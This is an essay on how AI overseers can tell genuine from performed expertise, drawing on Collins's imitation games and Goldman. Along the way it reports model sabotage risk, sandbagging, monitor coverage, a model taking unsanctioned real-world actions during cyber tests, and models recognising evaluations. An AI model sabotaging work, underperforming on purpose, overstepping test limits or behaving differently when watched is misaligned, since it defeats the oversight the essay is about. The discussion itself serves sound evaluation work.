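# How overseers can tell genuine from performed expertise in frontier AI safety

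## The overseer's problem and the kinds of expertise

Frontier AI safety is the study and control of the severe harms that the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models) could cause or help people to cause. Much of the evidence about these harms comes from the companies that build the models. A company tests a new model, judges how much risk remains, and publishes the judgement with some of its reasons. A safety claim is a statement of this kind that a model or developer keeps a named risk below a stated level. Overseers are the regulators, board members and auditors who must act on such claims. Few overseers can run the tests themselves, so they depend on staff and advisers. Some of these people have mainly learned the vocabulary, and to a listener outside the field they can sound like those who understand the work.

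### One safety claim, three decisions

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". A misaligned model acts on aims its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging work assigned to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gives the same rating. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026).

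Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its "low" risk rating on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all of their behaviour and that the company doesn't know about. Others concern safeguards, which Anthropic thinks are "likely" to mitigate some kinds of harm and only "somewhat likely" to mitigate others. The first limitation the company lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, meaning that the first claim might be wrong.

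A regulator must decide whether to accept the rating, ask for more evidence or intervene. To decide well, it must know which of the eight claims would do the most damage if it failed. For example, if a model can hide what it can do, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence for all the other claims.

A company director has to decide whether the firm should keep building and using such models at this level of risk. Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal system, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than its best public model. That plan does not settle the director's question. Anthropic argues in its risk report that catastrophic harm from customers' use is unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company, so withholding a model from customers leaves most of the risk in place.

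The auditor's job is narrower. Some of the eight claims depend on automated monitoring of what models do inside Anthropic. An auditor has to find out whether that monitoring ran, how much activity it covered and what it missed, and then sign an opinion on whether the evidence supports the claims as written.

### Why listening to the arguments is not enough

All three could call in experts, but the experts might disagree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined a different part of the same risk report, on AI systems that speed up AI research. Its reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)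 explains that Anthropic withheld from the public a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations even for the researchers who saw it.

Philosophers call the overseer's position the novice-expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traced it to Plato, whose Socrates asks whether a man can tell someone who pretends to be a doctor from someone who really is one. The philosopher John Hardwig restated the problem in 1985, arguing that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Hardwig still thought that one could gain knowledge this way. Goldman worried that "blind" reliance seems to leave the layperson with no rational grounds for trust, and he asked whether novices who remain novices can ever justifiably believe one expert over a rival.

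Scientists face an easier version of the problem when they judge their colleagues, since they can compare a colleague's statements with their own opinions on the subject. An overseer has no such opinions, or has too little confidence in them to rely on them.

Goldman divided what experts say into exoteric statements, which an outsider may be able to check, and esoteric ones, which only specialists in the field can check. That Anthropic pays a certain reviewer is exoteric. Most steps in a technical argument are esoteric, either because outsiders don't understand the terms or because they can't judge whether the claim is true. For example, one of Anthropic's sub-claims is that catastrophic harm from "diffuse sandbagging" is likely to be mitigated. A director may not know that this term means deliberate underperformance spread thinly over many tasks. A briefing can explain the term, but the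 director will still have no means of judging the claim. Glossaries and introductory courses have the same limit, so an overseer can feel much better informed after a good briefing and still be no better able to choose between two advisers.

Goldman pointed out that a novice usually lacks some of the expert's premises, cannot judge how strongly those premises support the conclusion, and does not know most of the objections that might defeat it or the replies to them. Not knowing the objections and replies matters a good deal in a boardroom, where there may be one presenter and nobody who knows what has been left out.

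Goldman did allow that listeners can judge arguments less directly. If one expert rebuts every point her rival makes and the rival never answers hers, a listener who can't assess any of the rebuttals may still reasonably infer that she knows more. This inference is fragile because speed and smoothness look like mastery, and Goldman noted that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have both without mastery. It also requires a rival for the expert to argue with. The other evidence he listed, such as credentials and track records, concerns the speaker rather than the argument.

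### Five kinds of knowledge

So the overseer needs an account of what there is to know about a speaker. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2016) describes a five-step scale of knowledge that he developed with Robert Evans. Tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, a standard kind of dangerous-capability test, can illustrate each step. In a typical test, evaluators ask the model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data.

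The lowest level of expertise is what Collins calls beer-mat knowledge, an isolated fact of the kind that brewers print on beer mats. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anyone can repeat that fact in a meeting, but nothing follows from it about whether the model is safe to release.

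Popular understanding, the next step, is the gist that a person gets from journalism and general books. Someone at this level knows what the test was for and that something went wrong, but usually doesn't know that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access or that Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Without those details, a reader can have the facts right and still make the serious mistake of taking nine in 43 as the rate of misbehaviour in everyday use.

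Primary source knowledge comes from working through the technical documents. A diligent reader of Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) learns of four other cases, easily confused with the British one, in which models reached real outside systems. In those four, the model had internet access by accident. The evaluators had told it that it was in a simulation without a connection, but a misconfiguration had put it online. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further case of similar or worse severity. The reader can report all of this correctly, but the document alone may not equip them to judge whether a Claude model reliably reviews transcripts from other Claude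 models, or what such a scan typically overlooks.

The first three kinds of knowledge need only general education and persistence. The remaining two need the specialists' tacit knowledge, which people absorb by spending time with practitioners and can never fully write down, so more reading is not enough to reach them. Collins gives the example of scientific papers that look exactly like others in the same journals but that everyone in the specialty ignores. An outsider cannot tell this from reading them.

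Interactional expertise is mastery of a field's language and judgement without the ability to do the work. People gain it through long immersion among practitioners. For example, someone who had spent years talking with evaluators would want to know, if a model scored poorly on cyberattacks, how hard the testers had tried to draw out its best performance. If told that the test network was sealed, they would ask who had confirmed it.

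Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work, which here means building the simulated network, running the model in it, reading the transcripts and tracing a strange result to its cause. People who have it can still make mistakes. Building such tests is contributory work, and a single evaluation partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's misconfigured cases.

### Where performed expertise begins

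People who talk about models without building or testing them may still have genuine expertise. The main evidence for this is Collins's own career. He spent more than 40 years among physicists who study gravitational waves, including an especially intense decade from the mid-1990s when he travelled to most of their conferences. By the late 1990s he could discuss the physics with them fluently and technically, although he had never built apparatus, done the calculations or helped to write their papers.

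Collins insists that interactional expertise allows a person to make sound technical judgements, not just to talk fluently, and he finds it throughout ordinary science. Managers of large projects choose between technologies without contributing to them day to day. Peer reviewers have rarely practised the exact techniques they assess. Committees at the US National Science Foundation, some of which he watched, reached technical decisions by talking rather than calculating. Even practitioners depend on interactional expertise, since each learns only one or two narrow specialties and must follow everyone else's through conversation. An engineer who trains frontier models has contributory expertise in training them, but may have at most interactional expertise in biological weapons tests.

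Collins concedes that the idea departs from his starting point in the philosophy of Wittgenstein and Peter Winch, which holds that nobody can understand a group's concepts apart from its practices. His leading example also comes from a field with decades of shared history, whereas AI evaluation is young and its methods change quickly. Fluency acquired two years ago may be out of date, so an overseer has reason to ask both how long and how recently an adviser worked alongside evaluators.

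Performed expertise is the fluent use of a field's vocabulary without the judgement that interactional and contributory experts have. The performer's knowledge stops at one of the first three steps of Collins's scale, but they speak like someone at the fourth. A lawyer who has read the system cards and tells the board that she cannot assess the test methods is not performing expertise, because she does not claim to know more than she does. Performers need not be deceitful, since people can pick up a vocabulary and sincerely mistake it for understanding.

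A figure from November 2026 illustrates the mismatch. Anthropic reported that 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored six or more out of ten for "evaluation awareness", the recognition that a situation is a test. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a score of six or more means that readings of the model's internal states connect the awareness to a concrete choice. A transcript in which the model recognised the test but acted no differently would score lower, so recognition could be more common than 43%. A fluent adviser might miss this and tell a board that the model knew it was under test 43% of the time. The harder question, which cheema presses, is how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour and in which direction. In Anthropic's document, cheema found little or no estimate of either.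 An adviser with judgement gets to that question quickly, because the answer determines how much weight a good audit result deserves.

Goldman separated a field's primary questions, such as whether a model can carry out an attack, from secondary questions about what the evidence is and what leading researchers make of it. Someone who knows only the secondary questions well is a borderline case, an expert in a weak sense. They can be very useful to a regulator who wants an overview of a dispute, and their expertise becomes performed only when they give their own verdict on who is right.

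Collins and Goldman disagree about whether expertise requires true beliefs. Goldman holds that an expert in the strong sense must have a substantial body of them. Collins defines expertise as fluency in a community's ways of thinking and acting, so a person can be as much an expert in astrology as in astronomy. An overseer can therefore use Collins's scale to learn whether an adviser judges as experienced evaluators do, but not whether those evaluators' methods predict what models will do in the world. That question is still partly open in a field this young.

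### Competence, honesty and independence

Suppose an adviser tells a regulator that a company's monitoring would catch most sabotage, and the claim is false. The adviser may not have understood how the company measured the detection rate. The adviser may know the true rate and conceal it. Or the adviser may believe the claim because it is comfortable to believe while earning fees from the company. The regulator hears the same claim in each case, but the first failing is lack of knowledge, the second is dishonesty and the third is conflict of interest.

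Anthropic treats expertise and independence as separate matters. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it lists expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, and then independence, which rules out holding equity in the company under evaluation. Its arrangement with the consultancy Accenture shows how an evaluator's independence can be in doubt when its expertise is not. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, and in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. It will pay Accenture for the work, and according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, it also says that pooled or government funding would be better. This open conflict of interest gives an overseer reason to examine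 Accenture's findings more closely, but it doesn't show whether Accenture's evaluators are competent or honest.

The dispute over METR shows that honesty and independence are separate questions. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but argues that under the rules for accountants it would probably have to recuse itself. METR's misalignment review raises a similar issue. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the outset of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication. They add that nothing was redacted and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. That describes how Anthropic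 used its power in this case, but the right to veto publication limits METR's independence whether or not Anthropic uses it.

Jurkovic and his co-authors also worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, so even a reviewer with every personal virtue may not have seen enough. In Goldman's example, a man describes passing cars to a listener whose eyes are shut. She may reasonably believe him until she opens her eyes and finds that he is wearing a blindfold. Testing the man's eyesight would not have revealed the problem, just as a technical examination would not have revealed METR's social ties and a disclosure form would not reveal that an adviser misreads the 43% figure.

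## What questioning by a real expert can reveal

An overseer who cannot judge an adviser's answers can ask an experienced evaluator to question the adviser. Collins and Evans turned this kind of questioning into a research method called the Imitation Game, which has rules and a score. Their experiments test whether conversation alone can expose someone who lacks a specialist's judgement.

### How the game works

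The name comes from a parlour game in which a judge questioned a hidden man and a hidden woman in writing, while one of them pretended to be the other. Alan Turing adapted it in 1950 as a test of machine intelligence. In 2004, Collins and Evans began using the game with human players again, to look for interactional expertise.

The judge and one of two hidden respondents belong to the group under study, for example AI evaluators. That respondent answers naturally, while the other, who is not a member, tries to answer as a member would. The judge makes up a question, sends it to both, and decides which answer came from the real member, recording a level of confidence and a reason. The judge can use those answers to choose the next question, and gives a final verdict after several rounds.

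Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, describe a current version in which judges ask at least three questions and rate their confidence from 1 ("uncertain") to 4 ("completely certain"). A verdict with a confidence of 1 counts as undecided, whichever respondent the judge picked. The score is the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

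Suppose that 20 judges give 12 correct verdicts, four incorrect ones and four undecided ones. The ratio is (12 − 4) / 20, or 0.4. A ratio of 1 means that every judge caught the pretender, while guessing would produce a ratio of 0. A negative ratio means that more judges were wrong than right. A pretender passes when the ratio is close to 0 or lower.

### Collins among the physicists

Collins first took the test himself in 2006, among the physicists he had studied, who try to detect faint ripples in spacetime called gravitational waves. One physicist wrote seven technical questions, with mathematics ruled out. Collins and a second physicist answered them by email through a go-between, so that nobody could see who had sent what. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The ratio is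 therefore (0 correct − 2 incorrect) / 9, or about −0.22.

Collins passed, but the score alone is weak evidence. Two judges guessing at random would both have been wrong one time in four. The seven undecided verdicts might mean that Collins's answers were as good as the physicist's, or that the questions were too easy to distinguish an expert from a non-expert. Nobody had checked whether the same judges could identify someone who did not understand the subject.

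*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) describes the larger test, about ten years later, which dealt with that problem. A physicist wrote eight new questions. One asked what kinds of noise a detector avoids by being underground and very cold. Another asked how ten times more laser power would change its sensitivity at different frequencies. This time nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same university department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers received all 72 answers in random order and gave each between one point ("does not know" the physics) and four ("knows" it), so each person could score at most 32. The table gives each group's average total.

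| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from two other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

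The specialists scored Collins two points below their colleagues and six above the astronomers. The astronomers' low marks are more surprising, because they were professional scientists who worked down the corridor from the specialists. They averaged only 2.4 points a question, where two meant "unconvincing". The highest-scoring astronomer had relied on seminars, papers read for review and policy committees, and articles at the level of *Scientific American*. An adviser who attends safety talks and reads every system card has prepared in much the same way. Three astronomers are too few to establish a rule, but their marks fit Collins's view that reading and occasional contact rarely produce a specialist's judgement.

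The marks that should worry a board most came from the two social scientists who did not know Collins's work. They gave every group between 17 and 20. Even physicists from other specialties marked poorly. When Collins later asked two of them to mark the answers, one gave all four groups between 17 and 19. The other gave the specialists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. Collins found the second physicist's marks puzzling and suspected that the marker was responding to style. An interview panel without a practising evaluator is likely to resemble these weaker markers, so impressing it is very weak evidence of a candidate's expertise.

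A judge's knowledge can also go out of date. Collins investigated why he had marked the physicists four points lower than their colleagues did. He had thought that builders put detectors underground mainly to escape the gravitational pull of shifting, wind-blown air. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but specialists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. He had marked correct answers as wrong because he no longer spent enough time with those specialists. An evaluator who has retired or moved into management could mark down a good candidate for the same reason.

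### Immersion in other groups

Collins and Evans also tested the effect of immersion on groups. Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, while most sighted people rarely talk at length with blind people. If immersion in conversation is what matters, blind people should be better at passing as sighted than sighted people are at passing as blind. Collins reports that they were, by 86% to 13%.

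The colour-blindness game works in the same way. Colour-blind people grow up hearing everyone else talk about red and green, so they should pass as people with normal colour vision more easily than people with normal colour vision pass as colour-blind. In the perfect-pitch game, the minority has the ability, which is to name a note on hearing it. People with perfect pitch have spent their lives among people without it, so they should be the better pretenders. Collins gives no figures for either game and doesn't say outright who did best, but he counts both as support for the theory.

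Long immersion does not guarantee that someone will pass. Segersven and Henttonen cite earlier Finnish research in which second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Years of contact are a reason to take a candidate seriously, but they cannot replace questioning.

### Objections to the test and to the idea behind it

The experiments with individuals are few and somewhat artificial. *Spot the physicist*, a sceptical Physics World review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, complained that they were redefining a whole field on the basis of one case study. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) concede that tests of individuals are rare and messy. In Collins's own test, the organisers banned mathematics, allowed no personal questions (such as who had supervised his doctorate) and edited the answers to remove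 obvious signs of style. Most of their other results compare groups, and later studies ran around 200 games in a country.

Collins and Evans also deny that a person must pass an imitation game to have interactional expertise. Someone who claims this expertise should at least consider whether they could pass an ideal game limited to technical substance and, if not, where they would fail. This exercise is useful for an honest researcher, but it doesn't protect against performers, who may sincerely imagine themselves passing. Collins and Evans observe that campaigners against vaccines often wrongly believe they understand the science.

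The reviewer criticised the ban on mathematics most sharply, because one equation would surely expose a sociologist. Collins and Evans had defended the ban by pointing to committees that decide by talking, and by arguing that many physicists hardly need mathematics. When the reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, he replied that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper better than a sociologist who could pass the game. The astronomers' low marks count somewhat against this, since general training in physics did not give them the specialists' judgement. But their test also excluded mathematics, so it cannot show who would be better at finding a mistake in a calculation. In AI evaluation, the equivalent skills are programming and statistics, and an overseer has no reason to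 leave them out.

Another weakness of the physics tests is that the judges read answers to questions they had not chosen and could not ask follow-up questions. Collins's argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the American detector project LIGO, shows how much a follow-up can add. LIGO was building instruments four kilometres long, and Collins doubted that its scientists yet understood the noise in such large machines. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down to the required level, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity.

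That would have settled the matter for most listeners. Collins asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled", meaning set up to accumulate more light inside the instrument. It had not, but the big detectors would have to be. He then asked whether the new configuration could introduce noise that the prototype had never shown. Barish said, "Of course," though he regarded such noise as a dull engineering problem, not a fundamental one. When Collins and Evans reprint the exchange, Collins stops before his question and challenges readers to guess it. He tells them that if they can't, they have less interactional expertise than he does, even if his clear explanation makes them feel they know as much.

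A deeper objection is that nobody can fully understand a practice just by talking about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that intelligence requires a body that can move about in the world. One counter-example was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who was almost completely disabled from birth yet spoke fluently. Dreyfus and Evan Selinger answered that she still had a body, with a front and a back. Collins replied that, if so, a very minimal body is enough. In his view, a society could not develop the language of tennis unless some of its members played, but a person can learn that language, and the understanding that comes with it, from the players without playing.

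The boldest version of the idea, the "strong interactional hypothesis", holds that a person with the fullest possible interactional expertise could match a practitioner in any test that uses only language. Collins and Evans say they did not really believe it when they began the experiments with blind people, and were surprised not to find its limit. They have since accepted that it needs some modification, because certain conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

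The researcher Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with deeper practical involvement in a field tended to understand it better. Collins and Evans reply that such people also hear more of the field's talk, so the finding cannot show whether practice or talk produced the understanding. Their reply is fair, but their own evidence has the same problem. To confirm the hypothesis, they would have to show that a successful pretender had learned from talk alone, and they admit that such cases are rare. For example, someone who has spent years among AI evaluators has probably run a few tests too.

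Critics also disagree about how widely to apply the term. *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins puts activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators on the same level, which could make the category less valuable. Plaisance and Kennedy want to broaden the definition to include anyone who can "interact interestingly" with specialists. Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, considers the distinction fruitful but finds its inventors' use of it inconsistent and needlessly vague.

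Collins and Evans reject the broader definition as "interactional expertise lite". Parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their children's autism had strong views, vivid experience and a great deal at stake, but these did not equip them to judge the medical evidence. Collins and Evans also accuse Goddiksen of treating classroom learning as immersion. In their view, a course makes a person an expert in classroom science, which is some way from frontier research. A certificate from a course in AI safety has the same limitation.

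### Language models as fluent talkers

A large language model is trained on far more text than any human pretender could read, but it has no experience of working among specialists. Collins (2024) argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that learning from the internet is therefore different from joining a group. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a convincing list of six books it said were his. One had the wrong title and date, one apparently did not exist, and two were altered titles of other people's books, but these entries were written in the same style as the correct ones.

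Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, trace the gap to conversation inside closed groups of experts, where much scientific knowledge starts. They expect models to catch up once people write that knowledge down. In 2023, ChatGPT failed a trick version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, but models were solving it a year or so later. Collins and Thorne credit new human writing or manual corrections rather than better reasoning. Whatever the cause, a question that exposes a model's lack of expertise may stop doing so within a year.

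Collins then worked with two physicists and two computing specialists on a set of demonstrations, reported in *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026). They asked several models to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of ten. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected the pair, because the signal's frequency would be too low. Stronger models have come out since, so these traps may no longer work, but they show the kind of question that distinguishes understanding from a plausible write-up.

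In a second demonstration, the team gave GPT-5.1 ten papers by fringe physicists and told it to treat them as authoritative. They did this once for gravitational waves and once for the fine structure constant, a basic number in atomic physics. The physicists scored the unaltered model's answers between six and ten out of ten, and the altered versions' answers no higher than two. Both sets of answers were fluent. The co-authors who are not physicists say they could not have told the difference without help. They include Collins, who had spent decades immersed in only one of the two subjects.

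Current models do very well when the aim is only to pass as a person. *Who are you?* (2026) cites experiments in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it was given a character to play. Segersven and Henttonen expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish, because models have seen less Finnish text and everyday Finnish speech differs a good deal from the written language. In 36 games, judges made 17 correct final verdicts and 16 incorrect ones, and three were undecided. The model passed, since the difference between correct and incorrect verdicts, divided by the number of games, was only 0.03.

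The judges' reasons are more useful to an interviewer than the score. Language had been the most reliable clue in earlier games against human pretenders, but it misled judges against the model, with a ratio of −0.35 for the rounds in which they relied on it. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 rounds and were right in two of them. Questions about personal experience did somewhat better, at 0.14, and questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models reached 0.29, although that estimate rests on only 24 rounds. In an earlier game among rock climbers, a model also got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. AI evaluation offers fewer clues of that kind, because the work involves little bodily experience and its practitioners publish a great deal.

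Collins answered by email in 2006, which did little harm because no machine could have written his answers. Today an adviser can pass written questions to a model, and the examiner may end up grading the model (AI-written text causes similar trouble in job applications). Live typing doesn't prevent this, because a model can reply in real time, as one did to the Finnish judges. The questioning has to happen aloud, preferably in one room and without devices. Evaluators use models in their daily work, and an employer can test this skill separately with a sample of that work.

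### Questioning a would-be evaluator

A regulator hiring an AI evaluator could adapt the design of the second physics test. It would borrow about six practising evaluators from organisations with no interest in the appointment, two to ask the questions and four to mark the answers. Before meeting any candidate, the two questioners would try their questions on a few other working evaluators, engineers from neighbouring specialties, well-read outsiders and a current language model. They would drop any question that the outsiders or the model answered as well as the evaluators did. If the markers still could not tell the groups apart, almost anyone could pass, so the regulator would need better questions or markers.

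The interview itself would last about an hour, with follow-up questions encouraged. Somebody would then type it up, remove names, employers and habits of speech, and mix the candidate's answers with those of the working evaluators. Marking from text keeps charm and smooth delivery out of the result. Suitable questions might include these:

- **"A model failed all 40 tasks in a cyberattack test. What would you check before reporting that it can't do them?"** A well-read candidate will say that the testers may not have drawn out its best performance. An evaluator is more likely to want the transcripts, and to look in them for crashed tools, refusals and runs that hit the time limit. The interviewer can add that half the runs stopped in the middle of a command, and ask what that suggests.
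- **"A company's monitor caught nearly all the sabotage in last year's trial, and the company will use it on its new model. What would you ask?"** This has the same form as Barish's argument about the prototype. Good answers look for what has changed, such as the tools the model can use, the length of its tasks, or whether it knows how the monitor works.
- **"The report says that the test network was sealed. It also says that the model downloaded a software package from a public library halfway through. What happened?"** Either the testers had put a copy of the library inside the network or the network was not sealed. Someone who has worked with such networks should notice the problem without a hint.
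- **"Which published result do people in your specialty ignore, and how did you find out?"** In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a respectable-looking paper linking gravitational waves to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked around among the specialists and found that he was the only person who had read it. The reasons matter more than the choice here, because evaluators will not all name the same result.
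- **"What did you believe about testing models two years ago that you no longer believe?"** People who have kept up with the work should have an answer and be able to say what changed their mind.

The regulator would have to replace the questions regularly, because candidates talk to one another and models can also learn good answers once they appear in writing.

Passing would show that working evaluators could not tell the candidate's judgement from a colleague's, but not whether the candidate could build the test network. The method also rewards agreement with the specialty, so if most evaluators trust some technique too much, a candidate who shares the mistake may outscore one who has recognised it. Passing also would not show whether the candidate is honest or has a financial interest in the company under review.

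Passing an expert's questioning does not settle how much say a person should have in a decision. Collins thought he had held his own against Barish, but he accepted that the decision about the detectors belonged to Barish, who had to answer for it. He suspected that an outsider might deserve more say if public safety were at stake, and imagined a case in which gravitational waves caused cancer near power lines. Collins and Evans explain that scientists tend to set aside their remaining doubts because they have to get on with their work. An outsider who understands the field well enough can bring those doubts to the attention of the people who must decide.

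## Fluency, credentials, endorsements and track records

Few overseers can call on six practising evaluators every time they meet an adviser. More often they judge advisers by what an outsider can observe: how well they speak and write, who recommends them, what qualifications they hold, who pays them and whether they have been right before. Most of these are among the five sources of evidence that Goldman thought a novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of bias, and past record.

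Goldman's verdict on these sources was mixed. Anderson (2011) was more hopeful, arguing in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can judge scientific testimony by judging the people who give it. She advised laypeople to check their expertise, their honesty, how responsibly they answer criticism, and whether trustworthy experts agree. Her scale of expertise rises from laypeople through science graduates and researchers in other fields to active researchers in the field and then its recognised leaders.

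Anderson's test case was climate change, a subject with decades of peer-reviewed papers, surveys of scientists and reports from national academies. Frontier AI safety has far less of this, and much of its important evidence appears in company reports. Anderson also advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus, which an overseer with a deadline can't do.

One of Anderson's checks needs no technical knowledge. Suppose someone denies that any fossils show one species turning into another, and a palaeontologist answers with a series of fossil whales. If the denier just repeats the claim, any listener can see that the objection has gone unanswered. Anderson contrasts this with a reply that at least looks like an argument, such as that two of the fossil whales don't count because they were reptiles. They were mammals, but a listener who doesn't know that would let the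 reply pass. So the check catches people who ignore objections, but not performers who always have a technical-sounding answer.

### Fluent speech

In 1970 a group of psychologists and psychiatrists attended a lecture called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", according to EdCentral's *The Dr Fox Effect*. The speaker, "Dr Fox", was an actor. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, who published the study in 1973, had coached him to fill the lecture with double talk, invented words and contradictions, along with jokes and references to unrelated topics. His listeners rated it favourably on an eight-item questionnaire.

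The study had no comparison lecture and did not test what anyone had learned. One of its authors then helped run a better-designed experiment, *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974), in which the same actor gave six filmed lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The three scripts covered 26, 14 and four substantive points, with stories and circular discussion filling the gaps. He delivered each once with enthusiasm, humour and warmth, and once without. The researchers randomly assigned 207 students to watch one lecture each, rate it and take a 26-question test. Nobody introduced the lecturer, so a title or reputation could not have influenced the ratings.

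| Delivery | Points covered | Average rating | Average test score (out of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was lively, removing most of the content made no statistically significant difference to students' ratings. When it was flat, students rated the fullest lecture well above the other two, so they could recognise content when the style did not distract them. The lively lecture with four points scored at least as well as the flat one with 26. A board that compares two advisers by their presentations may likewise be comparing a lively speaker who says little with a flat one who says much more.

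Students also did better on the test after a lively lecture, although Ware and Williams could not tell whether the students had learned more or just tried harder. An overseer therefore has no reason to distrust an adviser for being engaging, but audience ratings can't show whether an engaging speaker is an expert or a performer.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several new groups of students, and each group also rated the talk highly. But when the researchers asked directly about learning, the students said they had not learned much and knew they had simply enjoyed an entertaining talk. This suggests that boards could take a simple precaution after a briefing by having each member write down what they learned and which decision it affects before anyone says how good it was. This will work less well against a real performer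 than against Dr Fox, because real performers usually mix in many true facts.

Technical detail can also make a weak explanation more persuasive. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good explanation or a circular one. Some explanations also included neuroscience that was irrelevant to their logic. This addition made explanations more satisfying to laypeople and students taking a neuroscience course, especially when the explanations were circular, but not to neuroscience experts. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found the same effect in 2015 in experiments with 385 students, and adding brain images to the text made no further difference.

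An AI company's claim can be circular in the same way. "The monitor is reliable because it rarely misses sabotage" only restates the claim, and a paragraph about the model's internal activations would make it sound better without adding a reason. Overseers who have taken an introductory course may be misled too, since some familiarity with the vocabulary did not protect the students.

### Judges who had the right questions

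Overseers might protect themselves with a list of scientific criteria, as American judges have tried to do. In its 1993 *Daubert* decision, the Supreme Court told federal judges to screen expert testimony before a jury heard it, and many states adopted the same approach. The judge should consider whether a test could prove the expert's theory wrong (falsifiability), how often the method gives wrong answers (its error rate), whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it.

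Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges about the *Daubert* criteria in *Asking the gatekeepers* (2001). The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% a clear understanding of error rate. They gave the most weight to general acceptance, which lets a judge rely on what other scientists think. The researchers concluded that the judges' philosophy of science reflected the rhetoric of *Daubert* more than its substance.

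The criteria did change judges' behaviour. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) compared surveys of federal judges from 1991 and 1998, before and after the decision. Judges in the later survey were more likely to scrutinise expert testimony before trial and to limit or exclude it. The surveys could not show whether they were excluding the right experts.

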